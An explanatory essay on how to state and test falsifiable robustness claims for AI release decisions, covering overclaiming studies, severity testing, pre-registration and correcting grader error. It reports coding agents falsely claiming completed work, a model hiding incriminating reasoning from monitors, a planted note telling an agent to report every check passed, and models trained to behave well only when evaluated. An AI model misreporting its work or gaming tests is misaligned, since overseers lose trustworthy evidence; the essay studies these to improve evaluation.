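# Testable robustness measures for AI release decisions

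## What a robustness measure for one property is

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff test the model and decide whether the results are good enough. These models are large language models, programs that produce text and, when given tools, can also edit files, run commands and browse the web. A model that works through a task over many steps, using tools in this way, is called an agent. Nobody can work out how such a system will behave in every situation by inspecting its parts, so the release decision relies on samples of what the model did in test cases. A robustness measure turns one such sample into a number for how reliably the model keeps one particular behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon or reporting honestly on its own work, when conditions change.

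The evidence behind a release is extensive and usually mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's own scaling policy, cyberattack capability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developers and users intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capability. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators also informed the launch decision. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it was the most robust Claude model so far on an external test of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. Anthropic released the model to everyone as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in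 biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards.

A *release rule* specifies in advance which test results allow, delay or block the release of the *candidate model*, the model being considered for release. A *threshold* is the value of a measure at which the decision under the rule changes. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily block release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own framework, and the company released it with stronger protections.

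### An assistant that must not claim work it has not done

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real use. A developer asked an agent to repair a database that kept producing missing-table errors. The agent added some setup calls and wrote that these ensured the tables would exist. The developer restarted the server and hit the same errors, because the agent's setup routine discarded every chunk of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit it reported, but its claim about the effect was false, and this was discovered only because the developer checked.

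A *property* is one specified behaviour, worded carefully enough that a tester can score it as kept or broken in a given case. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents for false completion reports, uses two yes-or-no judgments. The first is whether the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task as required, and the second is whether the agent's final report claims that it did. An agent breaks the property if it claims completion without that support, while an honest report of failure keeps it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, whether or not the task came out right.

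An agent is asked to find a bug in one of forty files. It reads all forty, misses the bug and reports success. It has violated the property under the first definition but satisfied it under the second. Another agent happens to find the bug in the third file and falsely claims to have read the rest, which satisfies the first definition but violates the second.

The *scoring rule* is the fixed procedure for deciding whether an output breaks the property. Smyth and colleagues gave agents five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and made sure that all the files would fit in each model's working memory. A program then checked each run's record and counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line unique to that file. A second language model, acting as judge, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It labelled the run an overclaim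 if the agent claimed a full review, an omission if the agent did not mention the gap, and an admission if the agent disclosed it. The rule is deliberately lenient, since an agent that received just one unique line from every file could not fail.

The *failure rate* is the share of cases in a stated population in which the property fails under the scoring rule, so the same runs can give different rates. Across twelve models and 1,140 runs, Smyth and colleagues found 409 explicit overclaims, or 35.9%. But in 366 of those runs the agent had touched every file, so it had nothing to overclaim. Among the 774 incomplete runs, the rate was 52.8%, or 80.4% if omissions also count as failures.

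Rates can't be meaningfully compared when both the scoring rules and the populations differ. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real developer sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37.24%. Anthropic ran a classifier built to flag only clear-cut cases of self-reports that contradict what the model did. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes in the environments that model shared with earlier ones. These percentages don't show that Mythos 5.1 is two hundred times as honest as the agents developers use every day, because the models, tasks and scoring rules all differ.

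### Robustness of what, to what?

A failure rate from one fixed set of conditions is not yet a robustness measure. The usual intuition is that a system is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves open which changes and which output are meant, and how much the output may change. The gap has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness, but the relevant article gives no metrics or thresholds. The paper proposes asking of any robustness claim both "robustness *of what*" and "robustness *to what*".

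They build on Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, who split the concept into four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. The target is robust if, for every m in D,

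d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

where d is a distance and do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to the value m. For the coding assistant, T could be the rate of false completion claims under standard conditions, say 4%. D could contain five rewordings of each request, and α could be two percentage points. The assistant passes if none of the five moves the rate by more than two points. In the vocabulary of release testing, D is the *perturbation set*: the stated range of changes under which the property is supposed to hold.

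Two features of this definition matter for release decisions. First, it must hold "for every m", so the result depends on the worst condition in the set. Many published scores instead average over conditions, and an average can look fine even when the assistant fails badly under one wording. Second, the definition covers only how much behavior changes between conditions, not how good the behavior is, so an assistant that lied in half of all cases under every condition would count as perfectly robust.

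An agent can score high on robustness and still fail often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate robustness as an agent's accuracy under perturbation divided by its accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which carries their results, the agent with the highest robustness score, 0.99, has an accuracy of 50.3%. The ratio sensibly separates stability from skill, but for a release decision the useful number is usually the failure rate over the whole perturbation set.

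### Kinds of perturbation

The mildest change is rewording. An agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. Rabanser and colleagues generated five paraphrases of every task and found that models differed considerably in how well they handled them. Surprisingly, most of the same models still performed well when the testers injected technical faults, such as tools that timed out or returned errors.

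Deliberate attacks are different because the attacker searches for an input that works. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, by re-running those found in earlier rounds and using newer automated attackers. For the coding assistant, an attack might be a note planted among the files with instructions to report every check as passed. Attacks have no natural population to sample from, so the failure rate depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their scores.

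Changes of tools or setting lie in between. For example, a database might return its fields in a new order, or the agent might gain the ability to delegate work to helper agents, called subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of subagents on six models in 1,200 further runs, varying only whether the instructions required or prohibited their use. Agents required to use subagents touched every file more often. But among their reviews that were still incomplete, between 83% and 100% were misleading, depending on the model, and for the Claude models that share was higher than when subagents were prohibited. A tester who measured only thoroughness would have recorded an improvement and missed any change in the honesty of the reports.

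In ordinary use at scale, the variation isn't designed but comes from users, who phrase things badly, change their minds and bring files nobody anticipated. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison doesn't show how high either model's rate was.

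Finally, further training changes the model itself. OpenAI responded to false claims by an earlier model, o3, by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and in the tests by Smyth and colleagues they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This shows that fixing a problem in one kind of task is weak evidence about another kind, though it does not prove that the training failed where OpenAI applied it, since nobody ran the same test on o3. Successor models soon raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1, and a failure rate measured on 5.1 is relevant to 5.2 only if the upgrade preserved the property.

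### Why one overall score is not enough

Rabanser and colleagues offer the most developed argument for measuring properties separately instead of adding them into one score, and they draw it from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics in total. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still performs well under faults, changed formats and rewording. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks set rules, such as one against unauthorised changes to a booking, and how bad the consequences are.

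They do publish an overall score, the plain average of the first three dimensions. They keep safety out of it, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would average out nicely. Even the three-part average conceals a lot. Here are two neighbouring agents from the Princeton tracker, which evaluates 15:

| | Agent ranked 10th | Agent ranked 11th |
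|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The first agent broke a rule in about 16 out of 100 tasks and the second in about 3. That difference would probably decide which agent a customer-service desk that issues refunds should use, but the overall score doesn't reflect it.

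Rabanser and colleagues call their choice of metrics subjective, used two benchmarks, and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also had to correct their formula for outcome consistency, which at first gave zero to any task on which an agent's repeated runs did not all agree. Under the corrected version, (2p − 1)² with p the observed success rate, an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The case for separate scores does not depend on these particular metrics, because the developers' own evidence also supports it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models, but it is less honest under pressure than recent ones, more often going along with instructions to assert things it knows to be untrue when it judges the harm to be low. A single honesty score would have let the improvement offset the decline.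 OpenAI likewise found Astra better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, because Astra is less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning.

### Measurement, prediction, decision

Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of its 100 runs in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. This is a measurement of those past runs, so it will stay true unless someone finds a scoring error.

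Any prediction about the model's next hundred runs is uncertain, because chance alone would shift the count. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For 36 out of 100, the interval is roughly 27% to 46%. GPT-5.6-sol overclaimed in 34 runs, and these ranges are too wide to rank the two models.

Even that interval applies only to more runs of the same five jobs. Rates varied strongly from job to job, so it can't be extended to other jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, so the rate in everyday work could well be lower. It could also be higher, if models behave better when they recognise a test. More runs of the same jobs would narrow the interval but would not show whether the everyday rate is lower or higher.

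A release decision also needs a threshold, which testing cannot supply. Suppose a release rule blocks any model that overclaims in more than 10% of its incomplete reviews. Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of 61, so it fails by more than sampling error can explain. But the same failure rate can justify release in one product and rule it out in another. Freiesleben and Grote observe that a model supporting clinical decisions should have far less tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does. Someone has to choose the threshold and state it precisely enough that a test result could show the model does not meet it.

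## Stating a claim that a test can refute

Many claims about AI models can't fail any test, and the cause is usually their wording.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler explained it easily, though he hadn't seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who gives his life trying to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by an amount that astronomers could calculate in advance and check during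 an eclipse. Finding no shift would have refuted Einstein's theory.

Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that confirming evidence counts only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He also described two ways people avoid refutation: soothsayers word predictions so vaguely that they can hardly fail, and admirers of a refuted theory rescue it with a new assumption or interpretation. The claim "the model is robustly honest" allows both tactics. An agent that admits a mistake looks honest, but if it reports reading files it never opened, defenders of the claim can call this confusion rather than dishonesty.

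### When a passed test counts as evidence

One false report would refute the claim that a model never reports work it hasn't done. But release decisions mostly rest on claims about rates, and no set of runs can strictly contradict such a claim. An agent that fails 1% of the time could fail in 50 of its next 100 runs, though this is extremely unlikely. Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, argues that logic alone rarely refutes an interesting scientific claim. Researchers therefore need a rule for when a result counts against a claim, and reason to think that the rule will seldom lead them to the wrong conclusion.

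Similarly, a claim can pass a test without gaining support from it. According to Mayo, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test was *severe*, meaning that the claim would probably have failed, or passed less well, if it were false. She illustrates why agreement is not enough with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the clusters of holes. The holes agree with the claim that he is a good shot, but they would have agreed just as well if he were a terrible one.

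Mayo also describes a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. More than 100 people signed up for trials of it at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

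In simple cases severity is a number. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, uses the example of someone who takes 100 temperature readings from a body of water. Single readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so their average has a standard error of 1 degree, and it comes out at 152. The severity with which the claim "the true mean μ is below μ₁" passes is

SEV(μ < μ₁) = Pr(average > 152; μ = μ₁)

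or the probability of a higher reading if the true mean were μ₁. For "below 153" this is 0.84. For "below 154" it is 0.98, and for "below 151" only 0.16. The same reading is good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so a developer who publishes a measured failure rate still has to say which claim it is meant to support. Severity measures how thoroughly the test probed a claim. It isn't the probability that the claim is true.

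Many Bayesian statisticians reject this approach because they hold that, once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under one hypothesis compared with another. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the tester planned to stop at 100 runs or stopped when the results looked good. Mayo objects that such a comparison can strongly favour a claim that nobody has properly tested. One white swan rules out "all swans are black", so the comparison infinitely favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90%. Likewise, test results may be far more probable if a model fails 1% of the time than if it fails 50% of the time, yet not rule out a 10% failure rate. The remedy is to test a claim against its full denial, such as a failure rate of "at most 5%" against "more than 5%".

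The dispute about stopping rules is unresolved, but it matters less for a release decision than one might expect, because a Bayesian also needs to know about every run, including those the developer would prefer to omit. Whichever side is right, the reader needs a record of what the developer planned and what it ran.

### From "robustly honest" to a claim that can fail

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its coding agent, which reviews files for bugs, is robustly honest. A tester then catches the agent reporting that it read a file it never opened. Because "honest" is open to interpretation, the developer can answer that honesty only means not asserting what one believes to be false, and that the agent had lost track of what it had read. The developer can't give this answer if the claim names the specific property: "The agent does not claim to have done work it has not done."

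The developer can still decide afterwards what counts as a claim by the agent. If the agent reads thirty of forty files and writes "review finished", it is unclear whether it has claimed to have read all forty. The failure rate that Smyth and colleagues found depended heavily on whether silence about the gap counted. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method can create an apparent effect or reverse it. The study identified 29 choices that an analyst could make differently. The developer's own claim therefore has to specify the scoring rule, including the grader model and its prompt.

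If a critic then finds a high failure rate in security audits, the developer could reply that security audits aren't typical work. The developer could also dilute the rate with easy jobs that the agent always finishes, where it has no gap to hide. Stating the population of jobs that the claim covers prevents both, if the statement includes rules for excluding cases. Without such rules, a developer could drop the cases that fit badly, as the Duke team did.

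"Robustly" is still undefined. Without a perturbation set, the developer can dismiss any rewording that makes the agent fail as outside the claim, and a critic can reject the claim over a wording that no user would write. The developer also has to specify whether the claim applies to every wording in the set or only to the average across them.

A claim that a model "rarely" fails is compatible with almost any number of failures, so the claim should state a failure rate with a confidence interval. One failure in 25 runs is a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 20%. A developer who reports only the 4% leaves out the possibility that the model fails much more often.

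A claim with no date can always be about to come true. Confronted with failures, the developer can say that a fix is on its way or that the tester used an old version. The claim should therefore name the exact version and the day by which the result is due. Last comes the result that would count as failure, since otherwise a bad result can simply become a reason to run the test again. The full claim might read:

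> This claim covers version 4.2.1 of the agent on jobs drawn at random from last quarter's file-review requests. When the agent leaves at least one file unread, it presents its review as full, explicitly or by implication, in at most 5% of cases under each of six fixed wordings of the request. By 1 March 2027, a named grader model with a published prompt will judge 500 incomplete reviews per wording. The claim fails if the grader finds 36 or more presented as full under any wording, passes if it finds 15 or fewer under every wording, and is otherwise undecided.

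The two counts come from the 95% interval, which lies entirely above 5% for 36 failures in 500 and entirely below 5% for 15. If the true failure rate under some wording were above 5%, 15 or fewer failures would occur at most about 2% of the time, so a claim that passes would have passed a severe test. Counts between the two leave the claim undecided because 25 failures, for example, would fit a true rate of 4% about as well as one of 6%.

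Testing six wordings also makes a true claim more likely to fail by chance. If the true rate were exactly 5% under all six, the claim would be true but would still fail about one time in nine. A developer could reasonably ask for a higher count than 36, as long as it asks before the test.

Even a clear failure can be disputed. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that every prediction rests on background assumptions as well as on the claim under test, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Thirty-six failures might mean that the agent misreports its work or that the grader misreads its reports. Mayo's answer is to test each possible source of error separately. For example, biologists found an infectious agent that seemed to contain no nucleic acid, which contradicted a central doctrine of their field. Their preparations could have been at fault, but treatments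 known to kill viruses and bacteria left it infectious, and substances that attack proteins disabled it. For the file reviews, the equivalent is to run the grader on reports that people have already checked by hand, and to state beforehand how many grading errors would void the test.

### Fixing the plan before the results

A developer could write all of this after seeing the results, and the claim would look just as precise. *Pre-registration* means filing a dated claim and test plan before the results exist. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI research and governance, explains that this lets reviewers tell a prediction from a "postdiction", a hypothesis formed to explain existing data. The paper acknowledges that pre-registration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. AI research venues did not require it when the paper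 appeared, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows what a thorough plan contains. For each set of tests, the researchers locked a file before they generated any data. The file contained their predictions, the criteria for passing every stage, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the answers. Their software also compared the model's identifier with the planned version after every call and stopped if the two differed.

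*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further and fixed its plan for models that did not yet exist. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 released models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the final protocol, along with a rule for which future models would qualify. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify and served as the only confirmatory test. The researchers labelled the results from five later models exploratory. An AI developer could do the same before it trains its next model. This would prevent it from fitting the test to the model, but it could still train the model to do well on the test.

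Proposals differ on how early the plan should be public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether the developers of a test registered its design before they built it, including the claims it was meant to support and the criteria for choosing tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests where people try to make a model misbehave, sets the deadline at the deployment decision. By then the developer should have registered the categories of harm, the failure rates that the test is meant to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. The paper also recommends that developers publish the claim their evidence supports instead of the raw observation. For example, a reader can easily mistake the observation "We found no failures in 200 attempts" for a claim that the model doesn't fail.

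Plans sometimes have to change, and the most important thing is to keep the forecast blind to the results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers amended their plan after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and they published both dates.

Pre-registering a dated test plan lets outsiders work out how likely the test was to expose a false claim, because they know which other analyses the developer could not have switched to. It doesn't make the test severe, since a developer can register a test that almost any model would pass. Mayo warns that choosing a hypothesis beforehand doesn't exclude bias, and adds that researchers can sometimes use the same data both to arrive at a claim and to test it stringently.

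### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these demands into a marking scheme. It is a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can earn minimum or full credit for each criterion.

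For minimum credit on the falsification criterion, a developer must state in its report what test results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. If it concludes from low scores on easy tests that a model is below a risk threshold, it must state which combination of results would have put the model above it. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it pre-registered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. The developer may change the interpretation later if it acknowledges the change in the report.

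The difference matters because a developer can earn minimum credit by writing the failure condition after seeing the results, when it is easy to name one that the model avoided. For full credit, the report must say whether pre-registration took place, which tells readers whether the condition came before the results. Read literally, though, this requirement might also give full credit to a report that says there was no pre-registration.

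McCaslin and colleagues supply a model answer for an invented company. Before testing, the company told the British and American AI security institutes that it would raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five things happened:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get around its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
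- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger protections.

This is far better than most claims about AI risk, since an outsider could check the first three conditions against numbers. The other two depend on people's judgment at the time, so the company would need to specify in advance who sits on the panel and what "major" means. STREAM doesn't settle whether three out of five is the right bar. It states that it grades the reporting and not the quality of the tests, so a report could earn full marks for a test that had little chance of meeting any of its own failure conditions.

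### Can any test show that a model is aligned?

Careful wording cannot make every claim testable. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only under test conditions.

Let θ stand for everything that determines how a model would act in every possible interaction. The model's policy, π_θ(a | h, z), gives the probability that it takes action a after the interaction so far, h, when it has picked up a cue z that may reveal whether someone is testing it. Any test E covers only a finite set of interactions, H_E. The theorem assumes that models can act on such cues, and that two different models, θ and θ′, act identically on everything in H_E and differently elsewhere. The probability of any test transcript is then built from the same factors for both, so

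P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of test results D

and no analysis of the results can tell the two models apart.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always mark the bridge. One version of the agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path when it detects dense guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first failed in 0.009% and the second in 0.008%. In simulated deployment, where the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.381%.

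He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. It did so on every unseen prompt. This shows that such a model is easy to build on purpose, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one. When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two thirds.

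The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on its last assumption, that two such models exist. A similar limit applies to any finite test. A bridge that holds every test load might collapse under one that nobody tried. Engineers can accept this because inspecting a bridge doesn't make it stronger, but language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. This is a serious problem for the claim "this model is aligned". A test can refute the claim by finding a violation, but a model that behaves well only under test would pass just as easily as an aligned one. In Mayo's terms, a pass is therefore not severe evidence against that possibility, even after a million runs.

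The claim about file reviews is easier to test because it doesn't depend on why the agent behaves as it does. It is true if at most 5% of the agent's incomplete reviews in the stated population are misleading, whether the agent is aligned or merely test-wise. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can set bounds of this kind and expose concrete failures.

The people deciding on a release care about the failure rate after release. The claim "this agent falls into lava in under 1% of deployment episodes" would have passed the guardrail test even though it was false. It could still be refuted, because ten episodes drawn from deployment would have exposed the shortcut-taking agent with a probability of about 99.9%. A developer can get such episodes by monitoring the model after release, or by removing from the test any cues that distinguish it from deployment.

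Another result in the same paper limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, with the two equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then V ≤ √(2I). If I is 0.005, the failure rate after release can exceed the rate in the test by at most 10 percentage points. But a tester can't easily show that I is that small, because even if a classifier fails to distinguish test prompts from real ones, the model may notice a difference that the classifier missed.

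Claims about hidden properties can still have consequences that a test could contradict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that its proposed method for training a non-agentic AI would rarely produce a dangerous one. Part of the argument is that dangerous systems are rare among those with about the same training loss, the score that training tries to reduce. To test this claim, the paper proposes training many systems from independent random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in any group would refute the claim. The paper adds that finding none would not certify it, and that certification would need either a structural argument for why dangerous systems are rare or carefully calibrated sampling within each group.

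## Checking that the score measures the property

A developer can commit to a claim in advance, test it on thousands of cases and still measure the wrong property. The grader may misread the model's outputs. The score may reflect another trait, such as skill, or the test may bring out behaviour that users will never see. Adding more test cases makes the score more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

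### Correcting for grader error

Suppose a grader model flags 0.5% of a coding agent's reports as false. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the grader has probably missed some false reports too. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged. If θ is the true failure rate, the observed rate adds the failures it catches to the false alarms:

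observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to grader models. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.6%, the observed 0.5% becomes 0.001 / 0.796, or about 0.13%. Out of 100,000 reports, about 126 would be false, and the grader would catch about 100 of them. It would also flag about 400 honest reports, so about four in five flags would be false alarms. A release rule that blocks any model with an observed rate above 0.3% would block this one, although its true rate is less than half the limit.

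The same grader understates the failure rate when failures are common. At a true rate of 10%, it would report about 8.4%. Its false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true rate of just under 2%, and below that it overstates the failure rate. Its raw scores therefore understate the difference between good and bad models.

To find the two error rates, people have to label a sample of outputs by hand. When failures are rare, most of that work should go into acceptable outputs, because a tiny change in specificity greatly changes the corrected rate. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 reports are honest and the grader wrongly flags four of them. The estimated specificity is then the 99.6% above, but its 95% interval runs from about 99.0% to 99.9%, and over that range the corrected rate goes from zero to about 0.5%. If specificity is below 99.5%, the formula returns a negative number, because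 false alarms alone would produce more flags than the grader raised.

A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used a classifier to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and estimated the classifier's sensitivity from 70 labelled pairs and its specificity from 94. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, redrawing the sample of papers, the sensitivity and the specificity each time, and took the interval from the spread of the results.

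Low sensitivity is more dangerous for a release decision than false alarms, because it makes a model look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that handle customer transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If such a grader flagged 10% of an agent's turns, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. These figures are rough because the paper assumed a value for the specificity and counted defect patterns instead of individual turns. Its firmer conclusion is that an observed rate of zero could mean either that there were no failures or that the grader can't recognise them, and that only independent evidence, such as human labels, can show which is true.

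*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that developers can label outputs once and reuse the grader's error rates for a later model only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both models. That may not be true of GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning, which the grader reads, contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the simulation on internal coding tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, out of 54,218 tasks each. Two equally misaligned models would produce roughly these counts if the grader caught half as large a share of Astra's failures as of Sol's. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so this explanation is weaker for deleted data than for subtle deception.

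To rule the problem out, people would have to label a sample of the candidate model's own outputs without knowing the grader's verdicts. The sample would have to include many outputs that the grader passed. Agreement with a second grader model is a poor substitute, because both models can miss the same errors.

### Does the score track something else?

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, the score may not measure the intended property. For example, the overclaiming rate that Smyth and colleagues found across all runs depended partly on how thorough the agents were. A release rule based on that rate could approve a new model because it is more thorough than the old one, even if it is just as dishonest about the work it skips.

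Psychologists say a measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't capture things it isn't meant to measure. A depression questionnaire lacks it if the answers predict anxiety as well as they predict depression. Some overlap is harmless, since many people have both conditions, but it is hard to say how much is too much. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a relative standard, under which the score should predict each intended outcome better than it predicts the unwanted one.

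Coston's test starts from the assumption that the score fails this standard and asks whether the data can reject that assumption. It goes as follows:

1. For each outcome, fit a separate curve on held-out data that turns the score into a probability.
2. For each person, calculate the loss for each outcome, meaning how badly the probability matched what happened.
3. Rank the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted, and average the rank of the unwanted outcome.
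4. Shuffle the losses among the outcomes within each person many times, to see how often chance alone gives such a high average rank.

If chance would rarely do so, the score passes. Any other result is inconclusive, because the sample may simply have been too small.

Coston tried this on records of law students, using an algorithm that predicted from admission test scores and undergraduate grades whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The wanted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the unwanted ones were gender and race. Compared with the three wanted outcomes, gender was predicted worst for 45.7% of students and best for only 2.4%, so the algorithm passed for gender. It failed for race, which was predicted best for 91% of students. A version that Coston had trained to hide race also failed.

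The race result is weaker than it looks, because the data list 93% of the students as white. Even a score with no information about race would fail the test. After step 1, it would give every student a 93% chance of being white, which is an excellent prediction for 93% of them, so it would predict race better than either kind of grades for nearly everyone. The separate curves don't remove the effect of this difference in frequency, although Coston argues that they do. Other evidence does suggest that the original algorithm tracks race. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 at telling white from non-white students and only 0.63 at predicting first-year grades, which is what it was built to do. The failed test shows very little about the version trained to hide race.

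In a release test, this flaw would instead make passing too easy. If false reports occur in 2% of jobs and half of all jobs are long, a useless honesty score would seem to predict false reports far better than job length. A tester can avoid this by measuring how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome, or by choosing cases where both outcomes are equally common.

In Coston's second example, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, the results were inconclusive for both age and race. The example also shows that the outcome being predicted needs scrutiny, because the data record arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Coston warns that passing the test doesn't make an algorithm fair or ready for use.

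Nobody has established how well the procedure works for language models, but the same reasoning applies to them. The most obvious alternative explanation for an honesty score is that it measures skill. Such a score would rise with every new model, so each model would pass the release rule by a wider margin than the last. The developer could check whether the score predicts which reports people find to be false in new jobs, and whether it predicts this better than it predicts success at the task. The developer could also instruct one copy of an agent to conceal skipped work and another to disclose it. The two copies are equally skilled, so a valid honesty score should differ clearly between them.

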